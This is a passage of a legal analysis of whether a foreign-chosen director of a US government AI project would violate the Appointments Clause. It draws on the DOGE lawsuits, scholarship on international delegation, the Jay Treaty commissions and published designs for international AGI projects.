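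She was scathing about the "established by Law" defence, which she thought would let a President avoid the Clause by breaking another constitutional rule, which leaves the creation of offices to Congress. She wrote that, on the government's reasoning, a President could appoint a "Prime Minister" to veto laws, or "allow a foreign leader to direct American armed forces".

Judge Chutkan gave the foreign leader as an example of an obviously unacceptable result. Yet American troops have often served under foreign generals, and when a soldier objected to this, Judge Friedman found no violation of the Clause. Chutkan did not discuss that history. Her example was only an illustration, but it suggests that a judge asked about a foreign director of American scientists may start out sceptical.

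The states withdrew their claims in December 2025. That left four nonprofit groups, including the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose similar case Chutkan had joined to theirs. On 23 March 2026, in a second opinion in *State of New Mexico v. Musk* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, she dismissed two of the groups' claims but kept the one under the Appointments Clause. Although Musk had left the government in May 2025, she held that the claim could continue against whoever succeeded him and that a court could still cancel policies he had started.

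She also restated her answer to the government more strongly. If a President creates a powerful office alone, gives it unlawful powers and fills it without the Senate, she said, that is "more—not less—reason for Appointments Clause scrutiny". She was again assuming that the allegations were true.

Chuang had reached a similar result in August 2025, when he refused to dismiss the USAID employees' case except for their claims against Trump. Two trial judges have rejected the "established by Law" defence, but no appeals court appears to have issued a final ruling on it.

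### Does the missing office defeat the claim or make the violation worse?

The government's reading deserves more consideration than Chutkan gave it. The Clause governs how the President fills offices, so if no office exists, there is arguably no appointment that could violate it. The person's orders would still be invalid, but for the simpler reason that nobody had given him the power to issue them.

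Chutkan let the plaintiffs pursue that argument as a separate claim. That claim is harder to win because courts hear it only when the legal error is extreme and there is no other way to obtain review. If the Appointments Clause claim failed because the official held no office, some people harmed by an official with no legal authority could be worse off than people harmed by an improperly appointed one.

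Justice Thomas's concurrence in *Trump v. United States*, a case about a former President's immunity from prosecution, supports the opposite conclusion. Thomas questioned whether any statute had created the office of the special counsel who was prosecuting Trump. If he is right that the lack of a statute is itself the violation, it can hardly also be a defence.

No other justice joined Thomas, as Bell points out in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, but a trial judge, Aileen Cannon, took the same view and ended the prosecution of Trump over classified documents. The lack of a statutory office helped Trump in that case because he was challenging the official prosecuting him, whereas in the DOGE cases his administration wanted to use the same defect to protect an official.

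The Constitutional Accountability Center's *J. Doe 4 v. Musk*, a brief filed against the government in Maryland, makes the historical case for Thomas's position. The Center, a legal advocacy group, argues that the framers split the power to create offices from the power to fill them because British kings had used the two together for patronage. The Declaration of Independence complained that the King had "erected a multitude of New Offices" in the colonies. On this argument, an official whose post the President invented would violate the Clause twice, because Congress did not create the post and the Senate did not confirm its holder.

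Chutkan also relied on the D.C. Circuit's 2012 remark about positions that nobody had formally created. But the full sentence refers to positions "to which Congress assigned 'significant authority'", and Congress had assigned none to Musk. The remark would fit an international director much better if a US statute required federal scientists to follow the director's instructions but created no American post.

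The same is true of the Office of Legal Counsel's 2007 example of a contractor hired to supervise the Justice Department. OLC's definition of an officer requires legal power of some kind, which the contractor would have under the contract. The government could say that Musk had none. An agreement that puts a foreign physicist in charge of a federal laboratory closely resembles the contract in OLC's example.

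Holding no office seems more likely to make the violation worse than to excuse it. This is less certain for someone like Musk, whose power was supposedly informal, than for a director whose powers are written into an agreement and a statute.

### Proving who decided

If the Maryland case goes to trial, Judge Chuang will need to know who ordered the closing of USAID's headquarters and website, and when. By early 2026 the plaintiffs had questioned four witnesses under oath and received more than 2,500 pages of documents, but Chuang found that the government had not adequately answered questions about those two decisions. He concluded that the government had in effect admitted that the orders were given orally, with no written record. On 4 February 2026 he therefore allowed the plaintiffs to question Musk and two former USAID officials.

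The Fourth Circuit blocked this a month later by two votes to one. Judge Quattlebaum (2026) wrote for the majority in *In re Musk* that the plaintiffs must first try ordinary methods, such as questioning lower-ranking officials or asking Chuang to compel better answers. Musk might still have to testify later. Judge Roger Gregory dissented because he doubted that anyone else could supply the information. He also noted that Musk's title, Senior Advisor to the President, seemed to describe "an entirely informal role", which made it odd to give him a protection meant for the most senior officials.

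Before the appeals court ruled, Bell saw a risk that officials would later invent an account of who had made each decision. That risk is greatest when someone without a post gives spoken orders, because everyone involved then has a reason to say the decision was made by whoever had the legal power to make it.

Plaintiffs in Washington have fared little better. In July 2025 the D.C. Circuit refused to quash Chutkan's order that DOGE answer the states' questions (*In re Musk*, 2025), but the states later dropped out. In March 2026 Chutkan denied the nonprofit groups' request for early access to evidence but allowed them to ask again. The government has asked the Supreme Court to intervene in a separate dispute over DOGE's records. In its response brief, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (2026) presents the question as whether plaintiffs may ever seek even limited evidence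 on whether a White House body has "substantial independent authority".

Both Musk cases were still pending in March 2026, and neither appears to have produced a final judgment since. They could end without one. In September a judge dismissed a different DOGE lawsuit as the programme came to an end (Moore, 2026, *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended*). Courts can also rule against DOGE's conduct on other grounds. In October a judge held that the government's personnel office had broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE access to people's data (Rogelberg, 2026, *Judge*).

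### When a US officer's approval is enough

The government's best precedent on approval is *Andrade v. Regnery*, a 1987 D.C. Circuit decision about staff cuts. A staff member without a valid appointment had planned the cuts and largely carried them out. The court found no violation because a properly appointed official had final authority over the cuts and had approved them before they took effect. The court called it "an everyday occurrence" for staff to devise policies for which appointed officials then take responsibility.

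Chutkan gave two reasons why *Andrade* did not defeat the states' case. First, the judges in *Andrade* had evidence that the official approved the cuts, whereas she had only the states' allegation that nobody had. Second, the staff member in *Andrade* worked for the official, whereas the states alleged that Musk gave instructions to appointed officials and that those who resisted lost their jobs. The judges in *Andrade* did not decide whether that would be lawful.

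Suppose Congress creates no American post for the director-general of the example project, and the President tells the Energy Department to cooperate. The director-general phones the laboratory's American head and says a training run should stop. The staff stop it within the hour. If someone sued, the government would say that the American head made the decision on good advice. The plaintiff would ask what the head knew about the run, whether she had ever refused a request from the director-general, and what had happened to colleagues who had refused one.

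*Andrade* suggests that her approval would be enough if she had legal authority over training runs, considered the test results herself and was free to say no, even if the idea was entirely the director-general's. If the director-general could have her moved or disciplined for refusing, her approval would look more like the compliance that the states described. The project would also need her approval for each decision. The signature in *Andrade* covered a single plan, but a director-general who gives instructions every day would need many approvals, preferably in writing and with a record of any refusals.

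The wording of the project's rules also matters. One of Trump's orders barred agencies from filling a vacancy that a DOGE team leader opposed, unless the head of the agency decided to fill it. The agency head, an appointed official, could overrule the team leader's objection, but it took effect unless they did. If a rule said that no training run may start over the director-general's objection unless the Secretary of Energy decides otherwise, the Secretary would likewise be reviewing the objection, not adopting it.

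An international director would probably find it harder than Musk did to claim to be only an adviser. The executive orders gave Musk so little power that the plaintiffs in the DOGE cases had to build their account of his power from social media posts and witnesses. The governments that join an AI project will want the director's powers in writing, and if the founding agreement says the director "shall direct the staff", a plaintiff would cite that first as evidence.

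## What scholars say about giving US power to international bodies

In the DOGE cases, the government argued that someone without a legally created post cannot violate the Appointments Clause. The director-general of a shared AI laboratory would hold a post created by the member governments' agreement. The question then is whether an agreement with other countries can give US government power to people not appointed under Article II.

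Law professors have debated this since about 2000, as part of a wider argument over "international delegation". Most accept that the United States may promise other countries that it will follow an international body's decisions. They disagree about whether those decisions may also have legal force inside the United States.

### The accountability objection

Julian Ku, a law professor at Hofstra University, made the objection in general terms in 2000. He worried more about international delegations than domestic ones mainly because international organisations are "largely independent of other mechanisms of federal control", as quoted in Zaring's *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law*. Congress can cut a federal agency's budget or rewrite its statute, and the President can dismiss its head, but neither has these powers over an organisation that answers to many governments.

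Curtis Bradley, a scholar of foreign relations law, connected this worry to the Appointments Clause in 2003. He thought the Clause's formal terms might cover some international officials. He also argued, in a passage Zaring quotes, that delegations can conflict with the Clause's purposes even when neither the President nor Congress has taken power from the other. The Supreme Court has said that the Clause "limits the universe of eligible recipients of the power to appoint". If so, the President and Congress cannot solve the problem by agreeing to let other governments choose an official.

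This argument is persuasive about why the Clause exists, but less so about whom it covers. The Supreme Court uses the Clause's purposes to explain its test for an officer, not to replace the test. In *Auffmordt*, it held that a merchant appraiser was not an officer, even though he didn't answer to voters and took part in a final decision. Zaring, who is also sceptical, notes that nobody has won a case against an institution like NATO on this ground, and he finds it hard to believe that every complex relationship with foreign states must satisfy the Clause. He thinks regulation is a more open question, because Congress has an important voice in international economic policy.

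Harrison (2006), in *International Adjudicators and Judicial Independence*, fears that foreigners on an international tribunal "may be fronts for American power". Critics usually worry instead that foreigners will control Americans. He argues that a President and Senate who wanted a compliant tribunal could set one up with a few countries that had no stake in its work. He points to the International Whaling Commission, where Japan won support by encouraging countries that do not hunt whales to join and vote with it.

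Harrison was writing about courts, but his point also applies to appointments. A President who could not get the Senate to confirm a candidate might arrange for friendly governments to elect that person to run a joint project. The Clause's aim of preventing one branch from gaining power at another's expense may therefore matter more for an international body than it first appears.

### Bradley's remedy

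The argument for giving international decisions direct legal force starts from Article VI of the Constitution, which makes treaties the supreme law of the land. If a treaty says that a tribunal's decisions bind the United States, the decisions should be as binding as the treaty. Harrison answers by imagining a statute under which a panel of officers from an association of law schools conclusively settles disputes about the Clean Air Act. That statute would also be supreme law, but nearly everyone would agree that it was unconstitutional, partly because of the Appointments Clause.

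Bradley's solution distinguishes what the United States owes other countries from what US law requires of people. Courts would presume that an international body's decision creates only an obligation to other countries. They would not enforce the decision unless existing US law gave it domestic force or Congress passed legislation to carry it out. Without such a law, the United States might break its promise to other countries, but an official not appointed under the Appointments Clause would not have changed anyone's rights under US law. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Medellín*.

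Ku took a similar view. In Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013), he wrote that he and John Yoo would go further by presuming that most modern treaties, not just the decisions of bodies they create, have no direct effect unless the treaties provide otherwise.

Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, asks whether Congress can keep up. She describes three ways it could respond:

- It could pass a new statute for each decision, but Congress is slow and many international bodies issue decisions regularly.
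- It could commit itself in advance to every decision of a particular body. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in the methyl bromide case suggests that this would bring the constitutional problem back, although Daugirdas thinks the court was wrong.
- It could authorise the executive branch to carry out decisions without requiring it to do so. This keeps an American official in charge, but Congress may lose influence to the President.

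Her third option, adoption, is the only one that looks workable for a body that makes frequent decisions. The loss of influence she describes is a drawback, but the Appointments Clause does not forbid adoption, because the official who decides is properly appointed.

Bradley's presumption is a rule for reading treaties and statutes, so it does not apply when Congress clearly orders federal staff to obey an international official. Ku notes that Bradley recognised the unusual power of the NAFTA panels, whose rulings Congress made binding. The presumption is also easier to apply to decisions than to daily management. A court can treat a tribunal's judgment as having no domestic effect, but it is less clear what that would mean when a director has already moved twenty scientists to another project.

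By 2013 Bradley was less worried about most existing arrangements. According to Daugirdas, he found that the constitutional problems usually diminish when a delegation is considered alongside the relevant legislation, court decisions and history. For example, Congress had required American warrants for chemical weapons inspections when an owner refused consent.

### Golove's confederations

David Golove of New York University rejects the idea that only people accountable to American voters may hold governmental power over Americans. In his 2003 article *The new confederalism*, he calls this idea "the principle of exclusive national democracy" and points out that it appears nowhere in the Constitution's text. He thinks the Appointments Clause is a surprising place to look for it. In his view, the Clause mainly divides power among the branches of the federal government and barely addresses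 how the country should organise joint projects with other nations.

Golove's evidence is historical. Under the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, the states pooled power in a common Congress. Golove argues that the founders thought governments could create a confederation by treaty, but that a new national government needed the people's direct approval. If the Constitution's treaty power includes the power to join a confederation, the President and the Senate could give an international body authority over Americans.

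One of his examples resembles an international project with a governing council. In 1786 Thomas Jefferson proposed that the United States and several European powers keep a joint naval force at sea against the Barbary pirates. A council of their ambassadors at one European court would direct the force by majority vote, with votes weighted by each country's contribution. According to Golove, Congress considered the plan without expressing any doubt about its constitutional authority. Jefferson later wrote that Congress declined because it could not rely on the states to pay.

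The example shows that leading Americans did not object in principle to a joint council. But Jefferson made his proposal before the Appointments Clause existed, to a Congress that combined legislative and executive power. His council would also have consisted of ambassadors, and the Clause now requires the Senate's consent for US ambassadors.

Harrison adds that the framers changed the treaty power they inherited. A British king could make treaties without Parliament, but they had no domestic effect until Parliament acted. The Constitution let treaties become domestic law directly, and it gave the power to make them to the President and a Senate in which the states were equally represented. Harrison thinks the reading that best fits this new structure is that treaties can let international bodies bind the country but not settle disputes under its internal law. His argument makes Golove's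 reading less likely but does not rule it out. Golove does not believe that the founders' views rigidly control the Constitution's meaning today.

In *The Vesting Clauses and Foreign Affairs*, Ramsey gives a broader reason to doubt that treaties get special treatment. He argues that the framers did not regard foreign affairs as a separate constitutional category, so disputes about them should follow the same rules as domestic ones. On his approach, a director-general's foreign origins would not justify treating the post more leniently. The test would be whether the director exercises governmental power that the Constitution assigns to someone else.

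### What the Jay Treaty commissions did

Both sides of the debate have to account for the Jay Treaty of 1794, because President Washington and the Senate agreed to let people chosen by Britain decide what the United States owed. The treaty set up three commissions. One, with three members, identified the river that marked part of the border between Maine and Canada. The other two had five members each. The one in London heard claims over captured ships, and the one in Philadelphia heard British merchants' claims for debts Americans had owed them since before the Revolution.

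Each government chose two members of each five-member commission, and those four drew lots for the fifth if they could not agree. The draw gave the London commission an American, the painter John Trumbull, and the Philadelphia commission an Englishman, John Guillemard. The three Britons in Philadelphia could therefore outvote the two Americans on how much the US Treasury should pay.

The treaty made the Philadelphia commission's awards "final and conclusive" on whether a claim was just and how much was owed. The United States agreed to pay in coin. But under the Constitution, the Treasury could not pay an award until Congress appropriated the money. In 1796 the House of Representatives insisted that it was free to refuse. It asked Washington for the negotiating papers, and he declined. The House then voted 51 to 48 to carry out the treaty.

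Opponents raised the Appointments Clause objection that Hamilton answered, and also complained that the commissioners would do the work of judges outside the federal courts. Hamilton's side prevailed, but the House's vote suggests that the awards worked more like a WTO ruling than a trade panel's, because Congress still had to provide the money the United States owed.

In 1799 the two American members of the Philadelphia commission walked out over the majority's rulings on which debts the United States had to cover. The treaty required at least one member from each side to be present, so the commission could not continue. Britain responded by suspending the London commission. In 1802 the two governments settled claims of more than £5 million for £600,000, and the London commission resumed and finished its work in 1804.

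The Americans who walked out had valid appointments under Article II, and their absence stopped the foreign majority. A director-general who gives orders alone would not face even that crude check.

The commissions differed from a standing director more clearly in having a closed list of work than in how long they lasted. The London commission existed for about eight years, longer than many directors' terms. But claimants normally had eighteen months to file, and once the commissioners had decided those claims there was nothing left for a successor to do, whereas a laboratory director's work would continue for as long as the laboratory did. Hamilton's defence of temporary arbitrators therefore gives very little support to a permanent international director.

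### *Reid v. Covert* and the limits of a treaty

A defender of the director could argue more boldly that a treaty can override the Appointments Clause even if the clause would normally apply. The main obstacle is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at an American base in England. An agreement with Britain let US military courts try soldiers' relatives, and a court-martial convicted her of murder without a jury. The Supreme Court first upheld such trials, then reheard the case and ruled for Covert.

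Justice Hugo Black wrote for four justices that no agreement with another country can give any branch of government power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". The government's side had an argument from the text of Article VI, which gives supremacy to statutes made "in Pursuance" of the Constitution, but to treaties made "under the Authority of the United States". This difference might suggest that treaties need not comply with the Constitution. Black explained that the drafters chose the wording so that treaties made before 1789, including the peace with Britain, would remain valid. He added that if treaties could override the Constitution, the President and the Senate could in effect amend it without the amendment procedure.

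*Reid* does not settle the matter by itself. Two of the justices who voted for Covert limited their reasoning to death penalty cases, so Black's opinion did not have a majority. The case also concerned a defendant's right to a jury, not the structure of government. *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) gives the defender some support, because the Supreme Court let Congress protect migratory birds under a treaty even though Congress might have lacked the power to do so without one. Black said *Holland* was different because the treaty in that case did not conflict with any specific provision of the Constitution.

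The Appointments Clause is a specific provision, and the Supreme Court calls its methods the "exclusive means" of appointing an officer. In *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890), the Court said that the treaty power does not extend to "what the Constitution forbids". The Heritage Foundation's *Treaty Clause* observes that the treaty power and the appointment power appear in the same sentence of Article II. This also counts against an exemption for treaties, since it would be odd if the treaty power let the President and the Senate ignore the appointment rules in the same sentence.

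So it seems very unlikely that a treaty could excuse an unlawful appointment of a US officer. Golove argues more persuasively that someone who serves a confederation is not a US officer. That avoids *Reid*, but it is still hard to show, as in the Puerto Rico and Northwest power cases, that the official really uses the organisation's power and not the federal government's.

Durling and West (2019), in *Appointments Without Law*, argue that the requirement that Congress create an office by statute covers only the "other Officers" in the Clause, because ambassadors, public ministers and consuls hold posts that the Constitution or the law of nations already establishes. If they are right, the US delegate to an international council might count as a public minister and need no statute, though the delegate would still need a presidential nomination and the Senate's consent. The argument probably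 would not extend to a director who manages a laboratory, since that job has little in common with a diplomat's.

### McGinnis's four models

In 1988 John McGinnis had told Congress that trade panels could not bind US agencies without proper appointments. By 2009 he was willing to allow binding international delegations on one condition. McGinnis compares four models:

- Under the administrative law model, Congress may delegate through either a treaty or an ordinary statute that approves an agreement, as long as the text clearly says so.
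- Under categorical prohibition, no international body may make decisions that bind within US law.
- Under categorical permission, such delegations raise no serious constitutional question.
- Under the treaty model, they are lawful only if the President makes a treaty that expressly provides for them and two-thirds of the Senate consent.

McGinnis prefers the treaty model. He does not want to ban international delegation, because he thinks it will sometimes be necessary, for instance to manage pollution that crosses borders. But he thinks it has greater drawbacks than domestic delegation. American voters cannot control an international official, the official's work is harder to observe, and undemocratic governments may influence who gets the job. Judges are badly placed to decide whether a particular delegation is worth these drawbacks. If a two-thirds vote were required, supporters of a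 delegation would have to persuade a much larger part of the country before it began.

He also expects that other governments wanting American participation would have reason to accept better checks inside the new organisation, because they would need to win over sceptical senators. He argues that his model fits the original meaning of the Treaty Clause. Under that model, the NAFTA panels "may well be unconstitutional", because Congress approved NAFTA by ordinary majorities in both houses. The chemical weapons inspectors' authority is easier to defend because it comes from a treaty.

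The two-thirds rule for treaties would improve political consent, but it is less clear that it answers the appointments objection. The Senate judges a particular person when it confirms an officer, but a treaty vote only lets it judge an institution, whose leaders may be chosen twenty years later from people no senator has heard of. Even if a large majority approved the treaty, voters would not know whom to blame for a bad director. The treaty model is therefore better as an extra safeguard than as a substitute for appointment.

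### Does delegation disperse power?

In 2004, Edward Swaine of George Washington University argued that federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, supports international delegation, even though it "superficially looks like a reason to dislike international delegations". States are supposed to keep the federal government from becoming too powerful, and Swaine argued that international institutions can partly serve the same purpose because no single nation controls them.

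Siegel (2008), in *International Delegations and the Values of Federalism*, replies that the effect on federalism depends on who would otherwise decide. If the fifty states would have made their own rules, moving the decision to one international body concentrates power. If the federal government would have decided anyway, the states lose nothing and the effect on federalism is uncertain. The federal government would otherwise direct a federal AI laboratory, so Siegel's objection has little force there. Swaine's argument is strongest in this case, because a council of a dozen governments would make it harder for one President to misuse the laboratory.

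But the Appointments Clause divides an appointment only between the President and the Senate, because the framers thought that spreading the choice more widely would hide who was responsible. The Supreme Court said in *Freytag* that "widely distributed appointment power subverts democratic government", and Bradley relied on that line. Swaine's argument gives a good policy reason to let other countries advise, inspect or withhold their own contributions, but it is a weak response to an Appointments Clause objection if those countries would choose the person who directs federal staff.

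### Rare delegations and ordinary ones

Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, think the debate exaggerates the danger of delegation. They define delegation broadly, as countries jointly authorising an international body to decide or do something. Even so, they find very few important examples, mainly the UN Security Council and the European Union, and see neither as the start of a trend.

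They also measure how active international courts are. Only 65 of the 192 UN members (34 per cent) then accepted the World Court's general jurisdiction, down from 60 per cent in 1950, and the court had delivered 104 judgments in disputes between states in over sixty years. The WTO's Appellate Body was busier, issuing 87 reports in thirteen years, but a losing country could ignore a report and accept limited trade sanctions.

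McGinnis replies that Guzman and Landsidle overlook the NAFTA panels, which decide Americans' rights under US law, and that pressure for new delegations will grow. Guzman and Landsidle have a good case against the claim that international bodies have taken over American government. But they expressly leave aside how power should be divided among the branches of the US government, which is the subject of the Appointments Clause. Their findings may make an AI project harder to defend, since there is little practice to cite if governments have almost never given an international official this kind of daily control.

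*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, the 2012 Harvard note, argues that courts should judge international delegations by the same standard as domestic ones. Under that standard, Congress may give an agency broad power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court struck down two statutes for lacking one in 1935 and had not done so again by the time the note appeared. Judging rules by whether they make people better off, the note finds little reason for courts to be stricter when the recipient is international. Countries often cannot agree on every detail in advance, so a ban on delegation could prevent them from solving a shared problem.

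The note covers only how much power Congress may delegate, not the Appointments Clause. Extending its principle to appointments would probably weaken an international director's legal position, because the ordinary rule on appointments is stricter than the lenient one on delegation. The Supreme Court has applied the Clause to the SEC's judges and the patent judges, for example. If courts treated the director like any domestic official, the director would need an appointment from someone the Clause allows.

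### Private bodies and borrowed authority

The closest recent domestic comparison is with private organisations that help run federal programmes. *The Controlled Substances Act* (2023) states the usual rule that a private body may assist an agency if the agency keeps the final power to accept, reject or modify its proposals. For international organisations, the article calls the limits on Congress "hazy".

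In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the rule for private bodies leniently. The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telephone companies to subsidise phone and internet service. A private company projects how much money the programme will need, and its figures count as approved if the Commission does nothing for fourteen days. Six justices found no unlawful delegation, because the company was subordinate to the Commission, which made the final decision.

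The decision concerned delegation, not appointments, but it suggests that the justices consider who actually has control. It could help an international body that prepares forecasts or safety assessments for a US agency. Relying on the fourteen-day rule for more than that would be risky. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2007 definition, a decision that takes effect through an official's silence looks like an officer's decision subject to review, and the company's projections differ greatly from an order to federal employees.

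Congress tested the rule further in 2020 by letting a private authority write and enforce safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission's oversight. The authority's power to write rules became easier to defend once Congress let the Commission change them. Appeals courts disagreed about its power to enforce the rules, because it could investigate or bring charges before the Commission had considered the case. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider the dispute in light of *Consumers' Research*. An international director's daily instructions would raise the same difficulty, since an agency can approve a rule before it takes effect much more easily than hundreds of small decisions.

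Gelblum argues in *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices* that people who act as mere agents of a properly appointed officer do not hold an office of their own. Courts have also treated an official as supervised when a superior can withdraw the official's power at any time. On this view, a director might exercise authority delegated by the Secretary of Energy, who could take it back at will.

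Gelblum writes about delegation within the executive branch. Delegation to an outsider faces an additional obstacle. Zaring explains that the D.C. Circuit does not let an agency delegate its decisions to an outside body without clear evidence that Congress intended it. In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Gutierrez* (2008), the court said this rule would apply if the Coast Guard gave its authority to the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. The Secretary would therefore need Congress's authorisation to lend power to an international director. The more freely the Secretary could take the power back, the more the director would look like an agent, and the less the other governments would have gained by choosing the director.

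## Applying the precedents to an international director of a US AI project

How much other governments would gain by choosing a director depends on the director's powers, which differ widely among published plans for a large government AI project. The goal in most of these plans is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any paid work more cheaply than people can. Writers on the subject have focused on safety, politics and cost, and have said very little about appointments.

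### Who would decide under the published plans

The most detailed international plan comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It borrows from Intelsat, the organisation governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Votes would depend on investment, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of them.

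Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include which company to hire, when to deploy a model, when to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what limits to put on its behaviour. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could not release a model without the agreement of at least five of its eight founding partners.

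In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a public-private partnership in which allies would have much less power. He considers decisions by consensus, by one vote per country and by votes weighted by contribution, but thinks each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the US government to make the decisions and notify or consult the allies. Their influence would come from their ability to leave and take their money, chips and researchers with them. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, a US-led project that has one main contractor and whose costs allies share.

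In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) plans for a purely American project. A civilian board of technical experts would approve or reject each training run at a new scale and each important use of a new model inside the project. An act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding.

Neither Forethought nor Belfield discusses how US law would treat the people in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest, because she would choose her board in much the same way as the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities. The President nominates up to five members of that board, drawing on a list of experts kept by the National Academy of Sciences, and the Senate confirms them. She proposes this method to find qualified people, but it would also satisfy the Appointments Clause. After *Slaughter*, the President could presumably dismiss her board's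 members at will, so her board would be a weaker check on the President than it seemed in 2025.

Belfield's plan raises almost no appointments problem, because the allies would only advise. Forethought's plan raises two. First, the American who casts 52 per cent of the votes would control nearly every ordinary decision, and would need a valid appointment because OLC's exemption for members of international bodies does not cover US representatives. Second, the partners could veto major decisions, and it is harder to judge how the Appointments Clause applies to that power.

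### Whose employees the scientists are

The example project is harder to defend than Forethought's or Belfield's international plan, largely because its director-general gives orders to federal employees. Both plans would have private companies do the work, and Forethought suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A company's scientists follow instructions because of their employment contracts, so a foreign manager at the company could direct them without any power under US law.

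The government already runs much of its science this way. The Energy Department has seventeen national laboratories, and contractors operate sixteen of them, including those that design nuclear weapons. The director of such a laboratory works for the contractor and manages thousands of scientists without a presidential nomination or a Senate vote. The department sets the terms in the contract and funds the work.

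An international organisation could hold a similar contract to run an AI laboratory that the United States owned. Its director could then hire, assign and discipline the scientists as the contractor's manager. This is probably the safest way to give a foreign director daily authority over staff without an Article II appointment, because it fits OLC's 2007 view of contractors and follows decades of practice.

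The practice has limits, however. Federal procurement rules have long barred contractors from directing and controlling federal employees. Hastings-Woodhouse expects an AGI project to employ both government staff and contractors. If the laboratory mixed them, the international director could manage the contractor's scientists but would need a US official to direct the government staff. The partners might also dislike an arrangement that the department could end by cancelling a contract.

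Lending federal scientists to an international organisation falls between these arrangements. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 already allows it, and the President could recall the scientists, as with troops on a UN mission. The loan would be easiest to defend if the scientists' home agency also kept control of their discipline and promotion, as the military does for those troops. It would be much harder to defend if it covered the whole staff of a federal laboratory, lasted indefinitely and left the scientists in the same building doing the same federal work.

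### Running the machines and controlling the money

A director-general who decides which experiment runs on a given day is managing property, much as the Maine timber agent did. So is one who schedules maintenance, chooses software or divides computing time among teams, provided a US official has set the overall budget and priorities.

Signing a contract to buy chips is different, because it commits public money. A contractor-run laboratory also buys equipment with federal funds, but under a contract that a federal official has signed. The example project could do the same by letting the director-general choose the equipment while an American official approves the purchase. For a purchase worth billions of dollars, that official would need staff who could judge whether it was sensible.

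Checking badges at the door involves no significant authority, but choosing which universities may use the machines probably does. Deciding who may see a dangerous model is also a matter of national security. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States and have the US national security community run their physical, computer and personnel security. He proposes this to guard against espionage, but it would also keep some of the most sensitive powers over the facilities with American officials.

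To stop the United States from seizing the project, Forethought's plan would give leaders of every founding member access to "kill switches" that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be on American soil. If the US government owned those data centres, a foreign leader could halt a federal programme without any US official's approval. Federal staff would presumably have to leave the switches in place, and the law requiring this would be the real source of the foreign leader's power, even if, as a defender could argue, switching off a computer gives nobody an order.

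Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse, and mentions a milder version in which each founding member would own a share of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought the others had broken the agreement. This version is also much safer under the Appointments Clause, because a country that destroys its own chips exercises no US authority.

### Research choices and decisions that bind outsiders

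Choosing a model's size, training data or design is ordinary scientific management. The stakes may be higher than in other research, but whether someone is an officer depends legally on the kind of authority they hold, not just on how much harm a mistake could do. This argument weakens as a decision reaches further outside the laboratory.

The nature of a decision about releasing a model depends on who owns the model. If a separate international organisation owns it, as Forethought proposes, the organisation is making an owner's choice when it refuses to publish the weights. If a federal agency owns the model, the same refusal is a decision about government property and probably also about government policy. If the international organisation can stop a private American company from releasing the company's own model, it is regulating that company.

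Under Forethought's plan, member countries would agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations without the project's approval, although the limit could change. An American company would therefore need permission from a body in which other governments vote. OLC counts issuing licences among the powers that make someone an officer, so an American agency would have to make the final decision, and the project could only advise it.

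The same distinction applies to denying access. A company may normally choose its customers, and an international organisation that owned a model could do much the same. Forethought proposes offering access to countries "in good standing" and cutting others out of trade in AI. The international organisation could withhold its own service from those other countries. But US law would have to impose any penalties on American firms for trading with them, and a US official would have to apply that law.

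Congress may already have supplied some of the power an international director would need. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) recounts that Commerce used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic switch off a newly released model, Fable 5, though the government later lifted the restriction. An international council that thought a private model dangerous could send its evidence to Commerce and ask for a similar order. An American official would issue the order under an American statute, so the council's members would not need US appointments just to request it.

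### Five designs on the same facts

Suppose the laboratory belongs to the Energy Department and employs several hundred federal scientists. The member states have elected a Canadian physicist as director-general for five years. She wants to start a three-month training run, but her American deputy thinks the new model will be too dangerous. Whether her decision is lawful depends on what must happen before the scientists act on it.

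If a statute requires the scientists to obey the director-general, the run starts as soon as she orders it. A court would then very probably treat her as a principal officer whom the member states had no power to appoint. Her lawyers would compare her to the foreign generals who have directed American soldiers, and would add that she gives orders only inside the government, not to private citizens. But those generals led temporary missions, and the President could recall the troops. The director-general has a continuing post, she spends federal money, and no American official can overrule her.

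Suppose instead that the run starts but the Secretary of Energy has thirty days to stop it. Voters could then hold an American official responsible, but the director would still exercise authority in the meantime, as the SEC's judges did in *Lucia*. The Secretary's review, together with a power to remove the director, would probably make her an inferior officer, whom the Secretary could appoint if Congress allowed it. An election by the member states would still be invalid.

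If the run cannot start until the Secretary signs, the director's position is much stronger. Like the staff member in *Andrade* who planned job cuts, she proposes and a properly appointed official decides. A challenger would have to show that the signature was a sham, perhaps because the Secretary never refused or had no independent advice. Requiring the Secretary's signature should work for a large training run or a release. It is doubtful for hundreds of small daily instructions, and under *Freytag* a few powers she can use without approval could be enough to make her an officer. Combining the signature requirement with a contractor's staff would remove much of that difficulty.

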